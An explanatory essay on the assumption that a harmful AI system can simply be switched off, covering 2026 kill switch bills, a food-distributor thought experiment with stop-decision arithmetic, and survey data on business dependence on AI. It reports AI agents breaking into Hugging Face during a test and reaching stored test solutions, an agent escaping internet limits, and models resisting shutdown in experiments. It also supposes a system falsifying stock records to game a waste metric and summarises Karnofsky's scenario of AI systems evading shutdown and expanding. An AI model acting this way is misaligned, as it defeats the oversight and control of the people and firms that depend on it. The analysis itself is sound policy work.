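# The "just switch it off" assumption and its reliance on intact manual operation

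## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer customers and plan deliveries, often with little human attention to each step. When someone worries that such a system might start doing harm, a common reply is that people could just switch it off. This assumes both that people can stop the system and that its work can go on without it. Public debate has mostly been about the first assumption, but the second matters a great deal wherever AI does something that people cannot go without for long, such as supplying food or running a hospital.

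### The claim in public debate

US President Donald Trump has recently made the claim bluntly. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, Axios, 10 September 2026) quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them", and then "We'll have a little gear. Boom." He had been more cautious in April, when he told Fox Business that there "should be" a kill switch, a mechanism prepared in advance to stop an AI system in an emergency (*Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI*, Financial Express, 2026). He did not explain how it would work, who would control it or when anyone would use it. In April he had treated the switch as something the government still had to require, but by September he was speaking as though it would simply be there.

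Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more careful when he told the BBC in mid-September that most major AI laboratories can already "pull the plug" on their systems, but that governments may eventually need to make kill switches mandatory. *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* (Rai) also quotes him asking whether a third party could verify such a switch. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism.

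The worry that this assumption answers is about as old as the working computer. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing granted that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but denied that people must therefore know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be" (quoted from the surviving transcripts in Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In December 2024, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, called "Can't we just switch it off?" a common rebuke to fears about AI. She mentions Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said a week earlier that people may soon need to think seriously about "unplugging" AI systems. She answers that a capable system might resist or evade the shutdown. That objection is serious, but it doesn't address what happens to the work the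 system was doing if the shutdown succeeds.

People have also used the same words for different things. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to what Fortune (2024) described as a "so-called kill switch", a policy of halting the development of their most advanced models in certain circumstances. A company could keep that promise without shutting down any model it had already sold.

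### Three meanings of switching it off

A made-up example helps distinguish the meanings. A regional food distributor buys from farms and manufacturers, stores the goods in one large warehouse and trucks them to a few hundred shops, schools and hospitals. An AI system orders the stock, routes the trucks and decides where each pallet goes in the warehouse and which goods leave first.

Suppose that this system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The developers rewarded it for reducing recorded waste, and it now keeps the figure low by altering the records so that spoiled food still counts as stock. This requires no malice or awareness. Gary McGraw, a security researcher whose views appear in The Indian Express (2026), objects to talk of AI models that "escape" or "lie" and traces the harm back to the people who built and deployed them. He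 may well be right, but either way the distributor's records no longer match its shelves, and it wants to remove the system.

In its mildest sense, "switch it off" means stopping this one product. *Stopping* an AI system means ending its operation by any means, from revoking its access to cutting the power. The distributor cancels the system's credentials and turns to a *fallback*, which is whatever takes over the function, whether people, older software or another AI system. Here the obvious fallback is a rival company's AI. Businesses replace faulty software all the time, and vendors sell tools for the purpose. Scribner describes one from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company account. Anthropic carried out a much larger stop in June 2026. The Miami Herald reported that the company disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos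 5 for all users after Trump ordered it to block foreign nationals from them. Those users could still turn to other companies' products.

Even a routine switch-off can take time. Earlier in 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to phase it out, according to the Financial Express. Officials evidently expected that replacing even one supplier would take work.

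Stopping every copy of a model takes more work. Copies may serve thousands of customers from computers in many places, and as Scribner puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". If the distributor's competitors bought the same model, the distributor and its competitors all need a replacement in the same week, and an AI supplier with room for one new client may not have room for forty. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Organizations ordinarily plan to get help from neighbours who are still working, but in a correlated failure the neighbours need help too. Even so, another model can in principle take over the job.

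Abandoning AI across an economy is the hard case, because no other AI system can serve as the fallback. *Abandoning* AI means permanently ceasing to rely on it and doing its work some other way. A society might want to do this if models from several developers turned out to share a dangerous fault, or if nobody could tell the sound models from the unsound ones. The distributor would then depend on *manual operation*, meaning human decisions and actions, with simple tools or non-AI software. Its suppliers, haulage contractors and bank would depend on it at the same time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has warned of a point past which society could not recover from a correlated failure of its automation.

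Much of the reassurance in "just switch it off" comes from experience with single products. In the remark Scribner quotes, Trump's example was a person who takes a dislike to "that robot", and one robot is easy to replace. This experience is weak evidence about an economy in which AI does the ordering, routing and payments, because when people switched off a product in the past, the rest of the economy was nearly always there to fall back on. Concern about such dependence grew in November 2026, after outages hit email, air travel and banking in the United States. Giella reports that officials denied any link between the incidents and ruled out a cyberattack.

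### The argument as a list of premises

For the hard case, the argument needs six premises:

1. People can find the AI systems and stop them.
2. Someone with the authority to stop them decides to do so.
3. Enough people can still do the work.
4. Those people have equipment to do it with.
5. They have good reason to trust the software they need.
6. All of this happens within the bridging time.

If all six assumptions hold, society can switch off its AI and carry on without serious harm. The food distributor example shows what each assumption requires in practice.

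The distributor can easily find the system it pays for each month, but the haulage contractor's booking tool and the service that monitors the freezers may use the same model. The distributor did not buy either of those as "AI" and may have no record of what runs inside them.

The managing director has the authority to cancel a contract but cannot decide for the suppliers or the bank. It is unclear who could decide for a whole economy. The Indian Express asks who should control a kill switch, who decides when to use it, and whether anyone should trust AI companies to use it themselves. Several bills in the US Congress would settle parts of this. Trump gave his own answer on 14 September when he wrote, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Whoever holds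 the power will also consider whether the remaining premises hold. A director who expects a shutdown on Monday to leave shelves empty by Thursday has a strong reason to wait.

Manual operation also needs people. Before the AI system arrived, eight planners ordered the stock and six dispatchers routed the trucks. Two of the planners are still with the firm, in other jobs. The important measure is *manual capacity*, the share of a function's normal output that manual operation can deliver at a given moment. The distributor's manual capacity was 100% on the day before it automated and has probably fallen every year since, as people left or forgot how to do the work and as the business grew. Hiring and practice can raise it again, but that takes time.

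Skilled people also need *spare hardware*, which is equipment that is available for the fallback, does not depend on the stopped system and was not damaged along with it. The distributor's trucks qualify if they can start without the system. The warehouse may not qualify. If its aisles are too narrow for a forklift and the automated cranes that fetch the pallets work only on commands from the AI system, even the two veteran planners cannot get the food out.

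*Trusted software* is software that the firm has good reason to believe the misbehaving system has not altered. The distributor has kept its old routing program and its stock database, but the AI system had permission to write to that database, and false stock records are the reason for stopping it. Backups from the past few months contain the same false entries. The staff could count the whole warehouse by hand, but that would take several days. A firm that can work entirely from paper needs no software and so satisfies the software premise trivially, but it needs more manual capacity because paper is slow.

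That leaves time. *Bridging time* is how long stocks, reserves and emergency measures can cover the gap before serious harm begins. Its connection with manual capacity is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Let *m* be the distributor's manual capacity. Let *n* be the share of normal deliveries that its customers need in order to avoid serious harm. Let *B* be the food already in shops and kitchens, measured in days of normal deliveries. Each day the stock must make up the difference between *n* and *m*, so for as long as *m* stays fixed below *n*, the bridging time *T* is

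*T* = *B* / (*n* − *m*).

Suppose that the stock equals three days of normal deliveries and that customers need 70% of the normal flow. If manual operation can supply 20%, the stock must cover the other 50%, so the bridging time is 3 / 0.5, or six days. With a manual capacity of 50%, it is fifteen days. At 70% or above, manual operation meets customers' needs without the stock, so the stock doesn't limit how long the firm can take to rebuild.

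In reality the firm would be hiring and training from the first day. If manual capacity climbs steadily from *m* to *n*, the average gap is half the opening gap, so the stock lasts if the climb takes no more than 2*B* / (*n* − *m*) days. The limit is twelve days for the firm that starts at 20% and thirty for the firm that starts at 50%. Suppose the climb takes three weeks at both firms, which have the same stocks and recovery plan and differ only in how much they can do by hand on the first morning. The first firm's customers run out of food after about a week, while the second firm's customers get through with almost a day's stock to spare.

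These figures are invented and the model is crude. It assumes food is evenly spread and doesn't perish, and it leaves out rationing, which would lower *n*, and army trucks, which would raise *m*. But it does suggest why the answer will differ so much from one function to another. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, so its *B* is close to zero and manual capacity has to be available immediately.

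The conclusion fails if any one premise is false. If the distributor overlooks a copy of the model, or if nobody gives the order to stop it, the misaligned system keeps running. If the distributor stops the system but lacks dispatchers, usable cranes or a reliable stock list, deliveries stop too. If it doesn't have all of these until the fifth week, it recovers only after its customers have gone hungry. A perfect kill switch would help find and stop the system, but it would not supply the dispatchers, cranes or stock list needed to keep deliveries going.

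The number of premises does not by itself show that the argument fails. If each of the six has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 53%. They are probably not independent, because a society that kept its dispatchers in practice is more likely to have kept its old software in order too. Without knowing how the premises are related, we can conclude only that the chance of all six holding is between 40% and 90%. That range is too wide to settle whether the argument succeeds, and narrowing it takes evidence about each premise and about the causes that could undermine several of them together.

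## Whether the systems can be found and stopped

AI developers stopped their own systems several times in 2026, so this is possible under some conditions. Stopping a system gets harder as copies of it spread and as its misbehaviour goes unnoticed for longer.

### Stops that worked in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has twice paused some of its own work. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. Then on 20 September an *agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable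 models (inference means running a model after training it). OpenAI set no end date, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI made these decisions itself, about systems on computers it controlled. A model still in training also has no customers, so nobody outside the company needs a fallback when OpenAI pauses the training.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June did reach customers. It began when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to the two models, according to a statement by members of Congress in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Anthropic kept Fable 5 off for about 18 days. Rival models were still on sale, so the obvious fallback for most customers was another AI model, and a firm that expects its supplier back within weeks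 has little reason to retrain staff to work by hand. The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop a model it hosts, but it provides very little evidence about whether the customers could have managed without AI.

In all of these cases the developer knew where its model was running and was willing to stop it. A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running a copy, whatever the developer or its government decides.

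### How late the need to stop can become clear

Someone also has to notice that a system needs stopping. The best-documented case so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into it between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

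OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and reports that they reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's production database.

The nine-day figure comes from a single incident, and the time could be shorter or longer in other cases. OpenAI may well suspect its own agents sooner next time. But this attack had a victim with every reason to investigate a break-in. The food distributor's AI system, which counts spoiled food as stock, has no such victim until a shop opens a bad pallet. Each day that the problem goes unnoticed also adds false entries to the records that staff will need after they stop the system.

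Identifying the culprit was also difficult in an exercise at RAND, a US policy research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council, which had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. A government that blames the wrong party may therefore spend the first days of a crisis on measures that leave the AI agents running.

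Many participants also thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. They said that if a rogue agent was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agent had spread so widely across computer systems. This is informed opinion about an invented crisis, and the scenario's designers chose how far the agents had spread. The participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and more resilient critical infrastructure. Resilient infrastructure would help people get through a shutdown whether or not the shutdown stopped every copy of the agent.

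### What makes a system hard to stop

A list that circulates among AI safety researchers gives six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- **Speed:** the system gains power or does damage faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people don't see how powerful it has become, or that it is doing harm.
- **Redundancy:** it runs in several places, so stopping one copy leaves others working.
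- **Dependence:** other things that people value would fail along with it.
- **Defence:** it can deter or fight off attempts to stop it, whether by hacking, persuasion, legal protection or weapons.
- **Expansion:** it copies itself or acquires new resources.

A system does not need all six to be hard to stop, and one strong one may be enough. They also differ in how much they depend on the AI itself. Redundancy, for example, is ordinary good engineering. Software companies design important services to survive a power cut at any one site, and a customer such as the food distributor would complain if they didn't. Companies also compete to make their products fast and indispensable. A system can therefore become hard to stop through good engineering and competition, even if it has no tendency to resist.

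Defence and deliberate self-copying are most worrying in a system that can recognize an attempt to stop it and plan around it. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but holding out against a government that controls the power supply would be much harder.

In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that a large enough population of AI systems could withstand people's attempts to unplug the servers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Assuming the first human-level system arrives around 2036, he estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He expects people to use such systems throughout the economy because it is profitable.

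Karnofsky thinks that if these systems coordinated against people, some of them would find computers safe from shutdown. They might persuade or pressure human allies into renting servers for them, or keep using a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. A fairly small set of such computers could run enough copies to earn money, recruit more help and expand.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the AI systems would coordinate at all, which Karnofsky asks readers to grant for the sake of argument. The Hugging Face incident makes this a little more plausible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. However, these agents were working on the same evaluation, and their coordination falls far short of a common plan among AI systems across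 the economy.

The other assumption is that people notice too late. Karnofsky accepts that the ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AI systems. If their intentions became obvious early, he says, people could drastically cut the number of AI systems by shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. He and someone who says "just switch it off" can therefore agree about what cutting the power does but disagree about whether people would act while the servers were still few, visible and in human hands. Karnofsky's account of how AI systems might avoid shutdown is speculative, as he says, but the nine days in July are a reason not to take early detection for granted.

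### Stopping copies that nobody can list

The hardest case is when copies of the AI have already spread to machines that nobody can list. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the Robot Insurgency exercise, considered three global measures for this case in another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), and found none reliable.

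One option is to release specialized AI tools against the rogue system. These would have to find and defeat it while staying under human control, when people had just lost control of another system. A second option is to shut down the global internet. This would require governments and network operators in many countries to act together, and it would help only if the rogue system could not do serious harm without a connection. The last option is to disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. The pulses would have to disable enough of the computers the system depended on, wherever they were, and people would have to accept enormous damage to everything else.

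Vermeer's paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would be preferable wherever people know which machines to target. His pessimism therefore applies once the search for copies has failed, rather than to most of the situations people have in mind when they talk about switching off an AI system, where somebody has a contract, an account and an address.

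The global measures can also damage the manual fallback. Shutting down the internet would cut off much of the non-AI software that manual operation needs, and a pulse that destroys a rogue system's computers may also destroy the spare hardware. For the food distributor, a manual capacity of 50% meant a bridging time of fifteen days. If the method of stopping the AI also disables the phones and half the trucks, and manual capacity falls to 10%, the same stock lasts only five days. A society that can find the systems early can use less destructive methods and will keep more of what manual operation needs.

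### Kill switch laws

Several politicians want to ensure that someone can order an AI system to be stopped. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. According to Nairametrics, Lieu complained that AI companies had no legal obligation to maintain a way of shutting down their own systems. His bill would impose that obligation on the largest companies. It covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down.

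After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. This would partly settle who has the authority to stop a system, at least for one company at a time.

The Act's definition of an incident includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so the food distributor's false stock records would probably count if the model behind them was expensive enough. But the definition excludes anything that happens within structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act might therefore not cover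 the incident that prompted it.

Its reporting deadline is also slow. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that rule had applied in July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to tell the government about an attack that began on 11 July.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to stop competing on safety once they meet the legal standard. His first point fits the July timeline, since no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop agents that nobody had yet traced to OpenAI. It is weaker for slower harms, where a clear legal power could save weeks of argument. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security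 Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the developer, not the government, would operate. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He was complaining about broad mandates, but his question also shows how hard it may be to say where an AI model ends and the medical service that uses it begins.

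In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea but did not make a kill switch mandatory. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether such a mandate was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

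The resulting report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists two further recommendations. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A demonstration would partly answer Jack Clark's question about whether a third party could verify a kill switch.

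None of this binds anyone until the state legislature acts. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and in late November he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The British government has not moved in this direction, and its 7 September update on AI policy listed no bill on the most advanced models.

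The proposals do much less for the people whose work would stop. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures when writing the rules on shutdown capability. One of these is moving an operation that depends on the AI system to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the Act does not require the rules to include a backup, and its list of actions for an emergency order omits one. An earlier version of the same model might also share the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

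The duties in the Act fall on companies that sell access to AI. A hospital or food distributor that uses it does not have to keep a fallback. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted in July that the bill raised concerns about continuity for business users. California's plan looks no stronger on this point, as none of the recommendations CalMatters lists deals with keeping the interrupted work going.

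The Act would require a developer that receives a shutdown order to notify operators and users, as far as practicable, and tell them how the order might affect them. This could be quite useful to the food distributor, which may learn only then that its haulage contractor's booking tool runs on the same model. But the notice would arrive with the shutdown, when the distributor has two experienced planners and about a week of food.

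## How dependence raises the cost of stopping

People may not use an off switch even if it works. The food distributor's managing director has a reason to delay shutting the system down if doing so would empty the shelves, and that reason grows stronger as the firm hands more work to the system.

### A rule for deciding when to stop

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm that stopping it would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping it. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss as small as possible should stop the system when

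*p* × *H* > *C*.

A rough estimate of the cost is

*C* ≈ daily value × share not covered by the fallback × days to restore.

The cost of stopping a system, *C*, is the value of a normal day's output multiplied by the number of days until normal output returns and by the share of output that manual operation can't cover. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability that continuing will cause harm, *p*, is greater than *C* divided by *H*, the loss that harm would cause.

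Suppose, purely for illustration, that a day's output is worth 100 and that *H* is 20,000, or 200 days of output. The threshold then depends on the fallback:

| Fallback covers | Days to restore | *C* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 450 | 2.25% |
| 80% | 60 | 1,200 | 6% |
| 10% | 60 | 5,400 | 27% |

A director who thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous faces an expected harm of 1,000 from leaving it running. With the best fallback in the table, stopping the system does a tenth as much harm, so the director should stop it. With the worst fallback, stopping does more than five times as much harm as leaving it running, so the director should leave it running, even though the AI system and the evidence against it are the same.

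Slow restoration does more damage than poor coverage in this example. A 5% suspicion still justifies stopping if the fallback covers only 10% but normal service returns in five days, but not if the fallback covers 80% and restoration takes two months.

Dependence can also grow faster than the evidence for stopping. Suppose that over several years the director's suspicion rises from 5% to 20%, while the fallback decays from the best case to the worst. Stopping was clearly right at the start. By the end, the evidence is much stronger, but it no longer justifies stopping because 20% is below the new threshold of 27%.

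The rule can also be used to calculate what a fallback is worth. At a 5% suspicion, the director with the worst fallback does best to keep the system and accept an expected loss of 1,000, while the director with the best one can stop at a loss of 100. The better fallback is therefore worth 900 at that level of suspicion, before subtracting the cost of maintaining it.

The estimate of *C* is crude because it treats every day of a stoppage as equally harmful. This overstates the harm when work can wait, since an office that loses its AI system for two days may catch up by the end of the week. It understates the harm when food deliveries are disrupted. With a manual capacity of 10%, the distributor's customers had five days before serious harm began, so the sixtieth day without normal deliveries would be far worse than the first. The rule also treats stopping as all or nothing, although the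 director might suspend the ordering and leave the routing running, or wait a few days for an investigation. These options are valuable when harm develops slowly and the investigation is likely to settle the matter.

### When the harm could be total

People who worry about misaligned AI often have much larger harms in mind than 200 days of lost deliveries. If *H* is the loss of everything, even a very high *C* should not deter anyone from stopping. Multiplying *H* by a thousand, to 20 million, lowers the threshold with the worst fallback from 27% to 0.027%. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason for governments to take small probabilities of catastrophe seriously.

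It may not persuade the people who have to decide, though. They can be nearly certain of *C*, which arrives within days and will be traced by everyone to whoever gave the order. *H* is a prediction about something that has never happened. Suppose a minister thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that a dangerous system would do harm on that scale, and ignores any smaller harm. The expected *H* is then back to 20,000 and the threshold to 27%. Even a correct decision may be hard to defend later, because the public sees the harm from the stop and no catastrophe, whether the stop prevented one or was a false alarm.

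*C* can also include deaths. If hospitals, food deliveries and heating all run on the system, stopping it may kill people, and the minister has to weigh possible deaths on both sides. In the extreme case where *C* is as large as *H*, the threshold is 100%, and even someone certain that the system was dangerous would gain nothing by stopping it.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought a well-known description of that extreme to many readers. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running are too complex for people to make, and people are so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

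Joy learned only after turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. The Washington Post had printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in 1995 after he threatened to send another bomb unless a newspaper published it. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

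The useful part of the passage is its account of how people become dependent on machines. Kaczynski thought people might drift into dependence through decisions that each brought better results, rather than choose to hand over power or have the machines seize it. Under the stopping rule, each such decision brings a benefit now and raises *C* a little, and nobody has to approve the total. When Joy told his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about a future in which people merge with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may be right, but people also become unable to do without a system by getting used to it.

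Calling this "suicide" implies much more than a high *C*. It implies that the fallback covers almost nothing and that people could not rebuild it before the stocks ran out. Kaczynski offered this as a possibility and gave no evidence in the passage of how likely it is. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, an early critic, Fulano, quoted the same sentence and answered that people already depend on machines. Modern cities could not last long without electricity, and few people regard this as a disaster in itself. Dependence becomes a problem for the decision to stop when people have a serious reason to want the system gone.

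### Who has to agree

"We could just switch it off" also doesn't specify who "we" are. The people who would lose by a stop can put pressure on whoever has the legal authority to order it. A patient could lose treatment, a shopkeeper could lose income, and others could lose only a convenience. Some people may also be attached to an AI system that they regard as a friend or partner. The less certain the danger is, the harder it will be to persuade all these people to accept a stop.

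Business groups already have figures they could use in such a dispute. In a 2026 US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their bottom line, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies for business, so these are not neutral estimates of *C*, but they suggest the objections a government would hear if it proposed a long shutdown.

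Competition makes agreement harder. If the distributor stops its AI system alone, it bears the whole burden and may lose customers to rivals that didn't stop. It also prevents only a small part of the harm if copies of the same model keep running elsewhere. Every firm in the industry might prefer that all of them stop, yet still keep its own system running.

Paul Christiano described a similar problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, when Daniel Filan asked him why it would be hard to take back work that people had delegated to AI systems. Christiano answered that if no other way of doing the work is comparably efficient, it isn't clear that people have a good way to opt out, and opting out might be a very hard coordination problem. He added that people might be unsure whether things were going well or badly until the systems had taken over the means of delegating the work to anyone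 else. The two difficulties he described were that people "don't have any other options" and that the AI systems could by then stop them from reversing the change.

Christiano was picturing a world with perhaps ten human-level AI systems for every person, running most of the major militaries. His remark is therefore weak evidence about a firm that uses AI to write its marketing emails. But the coordination problem can arise in less extreme conditions, as soon as AI gives firms an advantage that is too important for any of them to give up alone.

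*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the public may also lose the power to insist that AI systems be stopped. Economies and states, it argues, serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore apply pressure by striking or refusing orders. If AI systems do the work and staff the security forces, and taxes come from their owners' profits, this pressure weakens even if no AI system tries to seize power.

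Competition would probably drive much of this dependence. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that don't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. People may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, so the manual fallback can start to shrink before the AI system arrives.

Government support for displaced workers would not necessarily help either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people come to live on state payments funded by taxes on AI profits, the state gains leverage over them and needs them less. This arrangement would also raise *C*, because a government that ordered a general shutdown would cut off its own revenue and its citizens' income at the same time.

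The strength of this argument is that it explains how a stop could be in most people's interest and still not happen. But it is a theory about the future, and some of Kulveit and colleagues' figures show how much leverage people still have. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Switching off the AI would interrupt that progress, so the scenarios alone can't show that nobody would do it while *C* was still low.

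### How far firms depended on AI in 2026

How high *C* is now depends on what firms use AI for and what they could do without it. Surveys mostly measure use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The survey counted any firm that had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so the figure could include both a firm that runs a whole warehouse with AI and one that used it to draft a few emails.

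Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The figures differ partly because the surveys ask different people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom reported using generative AI for work. The share of firms using AI can also understate its reach, because most firms are small and large firms use it more.

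Most of this use still appears to have been shallow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026. The 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. About two-thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Firms whose output changed so little when they adopted AI would probably lose little output by removing it.

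AI use varies widely by industry. At the start of May 2026, 39.7% of information firms and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, but only around 14% of retailers did, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Bonney and colleagues put the figure at 50–60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The food distributor therefore uses AI more than most of the shops it supplies. Its bank is a more likely source of trouble, because many other firms depend on it to make payments.

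In a survey of 1,000 executives reported in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, 81% said that a seven-day outage at their main AI supplier would have a severe or critical impact. Seventy-one percent said switching suppliers would be difficult, and only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of what their organization depended on. Chief executives also told IBM in early 2026 that AI was making 25% of operational decisions, and that they expected it to make 48% by 2030.

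These answers probably overstate dependence in the wider economy. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that the 1,000 respondents were responsible for AI, data, technology or related functions, so they work where AI matters most. IBM also sells technology for reducing this kind of dependence. Nearly all of the respondents had presumably only imagined the outage they were asked about. Even if a seven-day outage stopped all output, *C* would be 700 in the illustrative units and the threshold would be 3.5%, so a 5% suspicion would still justify stopping for a week. Abandoning AI permanently would cause a larger loss if the firm took months to rebuild.

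Real outages have mostly been too short to test this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, and many users could wait. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI usually speeds up an application and is not yet a core part of it. He added that organizations planning to rely on it deeply have few ways to keep it available, and suggested that they prepare to switch between several models. Switching would help during one supplier's outage, but not if people wanted to abandon AI altogether.

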